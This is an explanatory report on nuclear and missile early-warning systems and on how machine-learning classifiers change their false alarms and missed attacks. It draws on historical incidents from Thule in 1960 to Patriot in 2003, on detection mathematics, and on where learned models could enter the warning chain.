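# How machine learning classifiers change false alarms and missed attacks in automated warning and retaliation

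## Early warning, false alarms and the decision to retaliate

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts meant to detect a missile attack before the warheads land. The United States and Russia have run such networks since the Cold War, and China is developing one. Armed forces use related systems in conventional war to warn troops of shorter-range missiles. In both, people and machines judge from indirect signals, such as the heat of a rocket motor or a radar echo, whether an attack is under way. The result can be a false alarm, which is a report of an attack when there is none, or a missed attack, which is a real attack that the system does not report.

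In older systems, which use threshold-based warning, engineers write the rules, and a computer reports an event when a measured quantity passes a limit or meets set conditions. A learned classifier instead uses a rule that a training program has fitted to example data. Replacing thresholds with a classifier changes the system's error profile, meaning which errors it makes, how often, under what conditions, and how predictable they are. This change matters most in nuclear warning, because a president may have to decide whether to retaliate while sensor reports are the only evidence of an attack.

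### The warning chain

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report for the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) divided the American system into three segments. Sensors detect a launch, computer centres and communication links analyse and distribute the data, and officers in command posts assess what the data mean and direct a response. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, makes the central assessment.

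US Strategic Command's 2011 Strategic Instruction 534-16 describes what happens to a signal inside this network. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, goes through the instruction point by point ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation).

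The instruction splits warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means distinguishing a missile launch or nuclear explosion from orbiting satellites and from background noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means determining whether the event threatens the United States or its interests, based on its location, heading and other characteristics. Notification means telling command centres, by computer link or by voice, who launched what, when and where. Errors can occur at each step. If a satellite detects a research rocket and analysts mistake it for an attack, the false alarm is a failure of discrimination. Strategic Command links each step to a rate of anomalous reports. Its staff can adjust that rate, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

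The main safeguard is dual phenomenology, the requirement that two sensors working on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, confirm an attack. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes how satellites detect the burning motor within seconds of launch and radars track the missile once it comes over their horizon. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a missile track on radar. Two infrared satellites that view the same plume from different angles can locate it better than one, but because both measure infrared light, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

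There is little time to confirm a warning. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Sankaran puts the shortest flights at eight minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command and control cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. An analyst who waits for more evidence lowers the risk of a false alert but leaves less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models this trade-off for the days before Pearl Harbor.

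Most warning signals never reach the president. Around 1980, officers sorted them through three levels of formal conference. The first, the missile display conference, brought together the duty officers of the command posts. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine ones in 1979, and another 78 called because a detection might have threatened North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to the second level, a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third, a missile attack conference, would include the president, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of none in American history. The number of "false alarms" therefore depends on which level of conference is counted.

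Some of the equipment in this description is no longer in use. According to Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, the US Space Force had by October 2026 retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, a 1970s design that still supplied warning data in 2011. Hayes acknowledges that newer rules may have replaced the instruction too, but a Space Operations Command directive (2022) keeps its standard, requiring warning units to supply reliable, unambiguous, timely and accurate information.

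### Trading one error for the other

In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Marsh (1985) sorted the possible outcomes into a two-by-two table by whether there was an attack and whether there was a counterstrike. The two errors are failing to answer a real attack and answering an attack that never happened. Marsh argued that nobody can make one error less likely without making the other more likely, which is true if the information stays the same and only the decision rule changes. Better sensors, or a better way of interpreting their data, can reduce both errors at once, and any case for using machine learning in warning has to rest on this kind of improvement.

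Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, worked through the trade-off with hypothetical numbers. In one example, an attacker launches 20 missiles within five minutes, the sensors detect each one with a probability of 0.7, and the system gives a warning if it counts 11 launches in five minutes. It will warn of the attack about 95% of the time. Natural phenomena also cause 20.6 spurious detections an hour, at random. About twice a year, 11 of these will fall within the same five minutes and trigger a false warning. By Turner's formulas, raising the threshold to 15 reduces false warnings to less than one in a thousand years, but it also reduces the chance of warning of the 20-missile attack to about 42%.

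Removing spurious detections at the source works much better. If they fall from 20 an hour to 10 and the threshold stays at 11, false warnings fall from 1.5 a year to fewer than two in a thousand years. This doesn't increase missed attacks, provided that the filter doesn't also remove real launches. These figures assume that spurious detections arrive independently. When Turner had them all arrive in pairs, at the same overall rate, false warnings rose from 2 a year to 149.

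The number of false warnings a state can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Turner thought two a year acceptable if warnings only put forces on alert pending corroboration. He wrote that the likelihood of a false warning has to be "vanishingly small" before anyone launches missiles in response.

### Strategic warning and theatre warning

American doctrine applies different standards to warning depending on who receives it. Strategic missile warning serves the president and other national leaders, and it concerns attacks that might call for nuclear retaliation. Because the decisions are so grave, Strategic Command requires this warning to be unambiguous and sees "little room for error" in it. In intelligence work, "strategic warning" instead means advance notice, often from intelligence sources, that war may be coming, and "tactical warning" means sensor reports of an attack in progress.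 Turner uses the terms this way, and Hayes finds that the instruction conflates the two senses of "strategic warning".

Theatre missile warning serves commanders and troops in one region. Shorter-range ballistic missiles arrive so soon that these commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning. Operators report as fast as they can, and everyone accepts that more reports will be false. Since the reports mainly support passive defence, such as taking shelter, a false report usually does less harm than a late one.

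The rules for theatre units define both errors. A "false report" is one that an operator released for an event that did not happen or did not meet the release criteria, and the unit must cancel it immediately. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but for which no operator released a report. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to send a report, for example pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or a war the site commander may cut this to one. Requiring two actions helps prevent accidental releases, but it does not protect against an operator or software misreading the data.

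Strategic and theatre warning share satellites and ground stations, so Hayes fears that a fault on the theatre side could disrupt nuclear warning. He also questions the word "unambiguous", which recurs throughout the instruction. Information in real emergencies is usually degraded, and he calls a system that presumes otherwise "misleading if not delusional". His criticism seems fair because the instruction also says that anomalous reports will never stop.

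### Launch on warning and automated retaliation

Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors report an attack and before the weapons arrive. Its purpose is to get land-based missiles out of their silos before the enemy can destroy them. Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show American officials arguing over it from the late 1950s onwards. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, saw it as a deterrent because an attacker could not count on catching the missiles on the ground. Critics repeatedly raised the risk of false alarms, since commanders cannot recall a ballistic missile as they can a bomber. The veteran official Paul Nitze thought the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. The Reagan administration decided not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would use it.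 The option remains open today. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that supporters of the current posture point out that nothing obliges a president to use it.

Officials also speak of "launch under attack". During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it identically to launch on warning, but Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, held that in practice it required commanders to wait for confirmation. Marsh, who treated the two as separate policies, found accidental nuclear war improbable under launch under attack and significantly more likely under launch on warning.

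In automated retaliation, a machine starts the response once set conditions hold, without a fresh human decision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must authorise an attack, from one "on the loop", who can only step in to stop it. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. The United States repeated its commitment in May 2026. The best-known step away from human control is Perimeter, a Soviet system for getting launch orders out after a strike on the leadership. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably does not maintain automated retaliation, but that it probably also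 lacks a dual phenomenology requirement.

These promises cover the decision but mostly not the evidence behind it. The Arms Control Association notes that states have not agreed on any limits on how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations. A president with only a few minutes and no independent source of information has to trust most of the warning. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, thought that the decision-maker is left "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems".

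### How far to believe an alarm

How much trust an alarm deserves depends on the base rate, which is how often real attacks occur among the periods that the system watches. Bayes' rule shows how. Take a yearly chance of attack of 1 in 10,000, a system that detects 99% of attacks, and 0.1 false alarms a year, or one a decade. In an average year the system produces 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000099 true alarms and 0.1 false ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is therefore

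0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.1) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. Ten thousand years of operation would bring roughly one attack and a thousand false alarms. Perfect detection would hardly change the result. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 years.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* explains that there is too little evidence to estimate such probabilities precisely.

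A crisis also raises the base rate of attack. Suppose tension lasts a month and the chance of attack in that month is 1 in 100. If false alarms still come at 0.1 a year, about 0.008 are expected in the month, and the same alarm now has a 54% chance of being real. Barrett and colleagues liken strategic intelligence to the prior probability in such a calculation. According to Blair, whom they also cite, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Heightened tension and one false sensor report could therefore have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way. In a crisis it might even have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

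*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) estimated that under launch on warning, about half of all lengthy crises would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack. This figure depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh had already criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation follows automatically when an alarm takes too long to resolve.

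In September, Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon wants AI that can identify such threats. The Pentagon is also replacing many parts of its nuclear command and communications network, which by some estimates comprises 250 systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the network. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, sees room for AI to improve how such a network processes, verifies and presents warning information. Richter and Tom describe Chinese analysts who expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and to give leaders more time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, accepts that AI could give leaders more time, but points out that a neural network's reasoning is hard to follow and that there is little data from nuclear crises to train one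 on.

Whether learned classifiers make false alarms rarer is a separate question from whether they help people tell when one is likely and why. In the example, a classifier that cut the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 0.1% to about 1%, but people might still be unable to say under what conditions the remaining false alarms would occur.

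## How threshold-based warning works and how it has failed

A threshold-based warning system turns measurements into reports in four steps. First, a sensor measures something, such as the strength of a radar echo or the infrared brightness of a patch of ground. Second, a computer estimates the background noise, meaning the readings the sensor would give if no missile were there. Third, it records a detection if the measurement exceeds a limit set above that noise. Fourth, it checks whether the detection recurs over several scans, since random noise seldom peaks repeatedly in the same place.

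Further rules then sort the detected objects. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes the rules for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars that the United States built in Greenland, Alaska and England around 1960. The search radars in Greenland and Alaska swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path and where it would land. Infrared satellites need a different rule. According to Hart and Goldwater, the American system compared each hot spot with signatures it had recorded from earlier Soviet launches.

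### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that noise alone gives readings with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and that a missile gives readings distributed as N(4,1). The two distributions overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. For a threshold t,

probability of a false detection = 1 − Φ(t)

probability of detecting a missile = Φ(4 − t),

where Φ(x) is the probability that an N(0,1) reading falls below x. If the sensor takes 10,000 looks a day, the results are:

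| Threshold | False detection per look | False detections per day | Missiles detected per look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.02275 | 228 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 13.5 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 cuts false detections from more than 13 a day to about one every three days, but the sensor then misses half of the missiles on any one look. Engineers plot the detection probability against the false-detection probability for every possible threshold to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Adjusting the threshold only moves a system along its curve, so detecting more missiles without adding false detections requires a better sensor, which has a higher curve. If a new sensor raised the average missile reading from 4 to 5, a threshold of 4 would catch 84% of missiles on any one look, still with about one false detection every three days.

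Repeated scans also help. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the computer reports an event only when at least two of three scans give a detection. If the scans are independent, the false-alarm probability for each set of three falls to about 0.0000055, or one false alarm every 18 days at 10,000 sets a day. The chance of detecting a missile rises to 93%. But the extra scans take time, and the independence assumption is weak because a harmless object in the beam will return an echo on every scan.

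### Keeping the false-alarm rate constant

A fixed threshold works badly when the noise changes, as it does for radar in rain, over rough sea or under jamming. In a standard model, noise power follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/μ). A threshold of 9.2 times the mean gives one false detection in 10,000 looks. If the mean noise power then doubles and the threshold stays the same, the rate rises to one in 100.

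Constant-false-alarm-rate detection, or CFAR, solves this by moving the threshold with the noise. In the common "cell-averaging" version, the radar divides the returning signal into cells by distance. To test one cell, the computer takes the power x₁ to x_N in N neighbouring cells and sets

T = α × (x₁ + … + x_N) / N, with α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1),

where P is the false-alarm probability that the designers want. The formula for α comes from averaging e^(−T/μ) over the random values of the neighbouring cells, which gives P = (1 + α/N)^(−N). The mean μ has dropped out, so the false-alarm rate is the same in weak noise and in strong noise. For 16 neighbours and a rate of one in 10,000, α is about 12.5. It would be 9.2 if the computer knew the noise level exactly, so having to estimate the noise costs the radar some sensitivity.

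The rule works only when the neighbouring cells have similar background to the cell being tested. At the edge of a rainstorm, a cell inside the rain may have mostly dry neighbours, which makes the threshold too low and produces a burst of false detections. Several missiles flying close together can raise the threshold for one another and go undetected. The rule keeps the false-alarm rate constant only for noise, so a strong echo from a real object that isn't a missile can still cause a false alarm.

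### Harmless objects that resembled missiles

Harmless signals were routine for American warning crews. Hart and Goldwater's counts for 1979 and the first half of 1980 were:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

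All 3,703 routine conferences followed either a sensor detecting a physical phenomenon or a change in the sensors' position or settings. The senators said that balancing the need to detect every launch against the risk of overloading the system with irrelevant detections was "a continuing problem". Possible threats came up nearly twice as often in early 1980 as in the previous year.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a missile launch from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, got the phone call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he found it "chilling" and wondered how to use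 the four or five minutes left. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The detections were correct, but one launch produced an unusual "threat fan", a projection of where the missile might come down.

The moon caused a more famous false alarm on 5 October 1960, days after the radar site at Thule in Greenland began operating. As the moon rose, the radar picked up its echoes in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. The display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest level at the time. The echoes were genuine and strong enough to pass the threshold, so the error was in the sorting step, which should have excluded them. Ray writes that NORAD staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed.

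Other accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, a figure that Ray's official history doesn't give. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a memoir by a former Thule technician, describes thousands of threat warnings and says the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters stayed locked for hours. The detail about the doors is doubtful, because Ray places the 1960 command post in a windowless three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base. McManus is more useful on the repair, which technicians called the "Moon Gater". When they expected the moon to rise in a beam, they had the receivers change frequency every second and a half. An echo from the moon took about two seconds to return, and by then the receiver had switched to another frequency. The switching left the receivers slightly out of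 tune.

McManus thinks the designers had not considered the moon, although the Air Force's 1957 requirement called for the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The original plans also gave Thule tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force left them out of the first phase to save money. Electrical interference from vehicles near the antennas and from the technicians' test equipment caused more false alarms after the moon. Satellites and their debris then set off both fans in Greenland and Alaska, and engineers installed a filter for satellites in July 1961. They had fixed each of these problems within about a year, but only after it had produced false alarms.

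On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds set off a false alarm in the Soviet Union's new Oko satellite warning system. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket plume would stand out against black space. That night the reflected sunlight lined up with one satellite's view and was bright enough to pass the detection test. The software failed to reject it, and the computer reported one launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said he had doubted that the United States would begin a war with five missiles and had not trusted such a new system. Ground radars later detected no missiles.

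On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators tracked a Black Brant XII rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase. It ended within minutes, when tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia. Analysts disagree about how seriously Russian leaders took the alert. The radar had measured the rocket correctly, and the mistake was Russia's failure to give the radar crew the launch notice that Norway had sent weeks before.

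### False data inside the computers

The other two threat assessment conferences had nothing to do with signals from the sky. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a simulated mass Soviet raid as though it were real. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Accounts differ on the level of alert. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces were on full alert, but according to a New York Times report cited in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, missile bases were on "low level alert".

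According to Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later secretary of defense, Odom told Brzezinski first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this story, but it also quotes a message in which NORAD officers said that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. Radar sites reported no missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that low tension with Moscow made people sceptical.

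Accounts of what caused the false alarm differ. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers crossed "inexplicably" into the live display. The Archive calls the popular story that someone loaded the wrong tape a distortion. UPI (2019) attributes the mistake to a lieutenant colonel who gained access to the wrong machine. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the precise failure, and four months after the incident his command was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The underlying weakness was that technicians were running tests on the live warning system. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but the request had failed for lack of funds. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a review by Congress's auditors, records that the command built an off-site test facility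 after the incident.

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a component that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts. To show that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, says that in less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles. Later it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

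NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed no attack, and its staff could not see what their system was sending to everyone else. Officers at the command posts rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference itself had triggered the post's procedures.

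Engineers then added a software check for the error, but it failed to catch it on 6 June, when false missiles appeared again and bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD switched to its backup computer, and later changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. The investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't get the chip to fail again in tests.

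Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. But the command posts had been in some confusion while they looked for the source of the false data, and the senators were less sure that the officers could have handled a real attack that arrived just afterward. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

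### Patriot in 2003

In each of these nuclear cases, somebody had time to look for other evidence. Crews of the Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system, had much less time during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in the US Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that 18% of the engagements by American units were against friendly aircraft.

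On 22 March the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes classification rules that used an object's flight profile and other features, including whether it answered an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. Engineers had based the rules on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them "very broad". Broad rules are less likely to miss a missile but more likely to misclassify an aircraft as one. The British board of inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

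The Tornado's descent matched the classification rules, and it didn't answer the IFF signal. Its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. A second IFF code, which all coalition aircraft used, could have identified it, but the Patriot battery had not loaded that code. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and nothing stopped the error before the missile hit. The board found that they had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

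In the other case, the computer classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board stressed that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. The some 60 Patriot units deployed may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Over a million observations, even a misclassification rate of one in a million would produce one error on average. The board also criticised a largely automatic operating procedure, designed for heavy missile attacks, in which crews learned to trust the software.

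Patriot had also missed a real attack in 1991, when a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not track or intercept an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) attributes the failure to a serious software problem. A small rounding error in the system's clock had grown over days of continuous running, until the system was searching the wrong part of the sky for the Scud.

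### Foreseen and unforeseen errors

These cases had five kinds of causes: sensor physics, hardware, software, procedure, and the context in which people interpreted a signal. Most cases involved more than one kind.

| Event | Main causes | Was the risk known beforehand? | Diagnosis afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thule, 1960 | Sensor physics, software | Apparently not | Clear, and engineers fixed it |
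| Simulated attack, 1979 | Software, procedure | Yes, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer | Nobody could replicate the failure |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Hardware, message design | Not this fault | Investigators blamed a chip, but the first fix failed |
| Oko, 1983 | Sensor physics, software | Glare was a familiar problem, but the software let this case through | Sunlight on clouds |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Procedure, context | Yes, Norway had given notice | Clear |
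| Patriot, 2003 | Software, hardware, procedure, context | Yes, from tests | Main shortfalls clear, exact causes partly uncertain |

Threshold systems have a reputation for making understandable errors, because an engineer can read the rules and work out why an input satisfied them. Engineers can explain the errors involving the Tornado, whose descent met written criteria, and the moon in this way, but that doesn't mean they can predict which inputs will cause trouble. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that rule-based systems can improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in novel ones, because they can only follow the rules they have. At Thule, the rules covered only the natural sources of false alarms that somebody had thought of.

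Hawley found that a series of tests before 2003 had shown Patriot misclassifying the objects it tracked. The developers didn't fully correct the problem, and information about it did not reach the crews' training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could. After the war, Hawley's team still found friendly-fire incidents "all-too-frequent" in a trial of new software meant to address many of these deficiencies.

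Some of the explanations were incomplete. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. In nuclear warning, even the frequency of some errors is uncertain. NORAD staff thought that computers or communications equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Brown warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might some day produce another false alert, which suggests that not all of the system's failures were understood.

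Threshold errors are usually easy to repair once someone has found the cause. Engineers could block echoes from the moon, filter out satellites or narrow the definition of an anti-radiation missile, and could predict fairly precisely what the new rule would do. A learned classifier might have been better than the original rules at telling the moon or a Tornado jet from a missile. It would not have prevented the alarms of November 1979 or June 1980, because the false data did not come from the sensors in either case.

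## What a learned classifier does in the warning chain

A learned classifier does some of the sorting that written rules do in a threshold-based system. The computer still compares a number with a limit, but the number is now a score from a formula that a training program has fitted to past examples. What a given score means therefore depends on those examples.

### From a track to a score

Suppose an infrared satellite picks up a hot spot in several successive scans, and a computer on the ground joins these detections into a track. The track could come from a missile, an aircraft using its afterburner or sunlight on a cloud. To build a classifier that tells them apart, engineers start with an archive of tracks that analysts have labelled real or false. They describe each track by its features, which are measurements such as speed, altitude and brightness. They do the same for radar tracks,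 using different features such as the strength of the echo.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum z into a score p between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x₁ is the track's speed and x₂ its rate of climb, both scaled so that 0 is the average in the archive, and b is a constant. Training means finding values of b, w₁ and w₂ that make the scores agree with the labels. The program measures disagreement with a loss, usually −ln p for a real track and −ln(1 − p) for a false one. A real missile with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes count for most. After each example the program moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

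new w = w + r × (y − p) × x,

where y is 1 for a real track and 0 for a false one, and r is a small step size. The constant b changes in the same way, with x set to 1.

Take b = −4, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1.5 and r = 0.1, and let the program train on a single missile track. The scores change like this:

| Track | Speed | Climb | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile (the training example) | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
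| Aircraft using its afterburner | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Sunlight on a cloud | −0.5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The aircraft's score also rose, because all tracks share the same weights. A neural network may have millions of weights and can take raw images as input instead of features that engineers chose, but its training follows the same principle.

Someone still has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the system reports a missile. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

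C_f / (C_f + C_m),

where C_f is the cost of a false report and C_m the cost of missing a missile. If missing a missile is 1,000 times as bad as showing an operator a false track, the threshold should be about 0.001, and even the cloud in the table will reach the operator. If a report could set off retaliation, a false one would cost far more and the threshold would have to be much higher. Moving it still trades one error for the other along a ROC curve, as with a radar echo.

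A classifier's scores are accurate probabilities only for the mix of tracks in its training data. The US Space Force has about 1,200 false alarms for every real missile event, according to its news release *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). A classifier that labelled every track false would be right 99.9% of the time, so engineers often train on equal numbers of real and false tracks instead. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the track is real. In operation, where false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1, the odds for the same track are 9 to 1,200, or a probability of about 0.7%. Engineers can correct for the difference if they know the operational mix, but that mix may change in a crisis.

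The labels also limit what a score can mean. A "real" track in such an archive is a missile launch, and no archive contains a nuclear attack on the United States. If the labels grouped research rockets with missiles, a perfect classifier trained on them would have given the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 a high score, and Russian officers could not have learned from that score who had launched the rocket or why.

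### Four places where learning can enter

A learned filter can remove noise before anyone looks at it. A filter that only discards detections can't cause a false alarm on its own, but it can cause a missed attack, and operators may never find out that there was something to see. A learned detector that replaces the original detection threshold can instead let more noise through, though that noise becomes a false alarm only if the later steps fail to reject it. Agahi also suggests using software at this early stage that detects unusual patterns in a sensor's readings and alerts operators to a faulty sensor. This software might not have helped in June 1980, when the sensors were working.

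A learned classifier can also identify an object that a sensor has detected. A single error is then enough to make that sensor's report false. Dual phenomenology protects against some of these errors, such as mistaking sunlight for a rocket plume. But if the classifier labels a research rocket as an attacking missile, radar will also detect the rocket, and the false alarm may pass the check. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

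The third place is sensor fusion, in which a program combines data from satellites, radars and other sources into one assessment. A fusion model can cause a false alarm for the whole system by wrongly matching unrelated signals. For example, if a satellite produces a false track while a radar is following harmless debris, the model may match the two and show officers one missile that both sensors appear to confirm. Fusion can also make the sensors' reports less independent, since they now pass through the same software. In 1979 and 1980 officers dismissed the false data by checking with the sensor sites, which remains possible only if crews can still see each sensor's readings separately.

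Finally, a language model might summarise intelligence for leaders. The summary can't start the formal warning process alone because it isn't a sensor report, but it can change how people interpret the next alarm. A mistaken summary might raise officials' estimate of the chance of an attack this month from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier, their confidence that an alarm is real should then rise from about 1% to 54%.

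Of the four, an object classifier and a fusion model can each cause a false alarm alone. The fusion model's false alarm is harder to catch because the sensors have already been compared. The risk from summaries may be the hardest to notice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that language models used outside the nuclear system could influence assessments that later shape nuclear decisions, without the decision-makers knowing. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks such models are still too brittle and opaque for this work. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

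### What armed forces have built, ordered and studied

The best-documented candidate for a learned system in operational use is Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the Space Force's new ground system for missile-warning satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted its data-processing software for operations on 23 September 2025. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, announced that the software uses "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every stage of processing. SciTec says this makes the system much more sensitive, so it detects stealthier missiles sooner and tracks them for longer.

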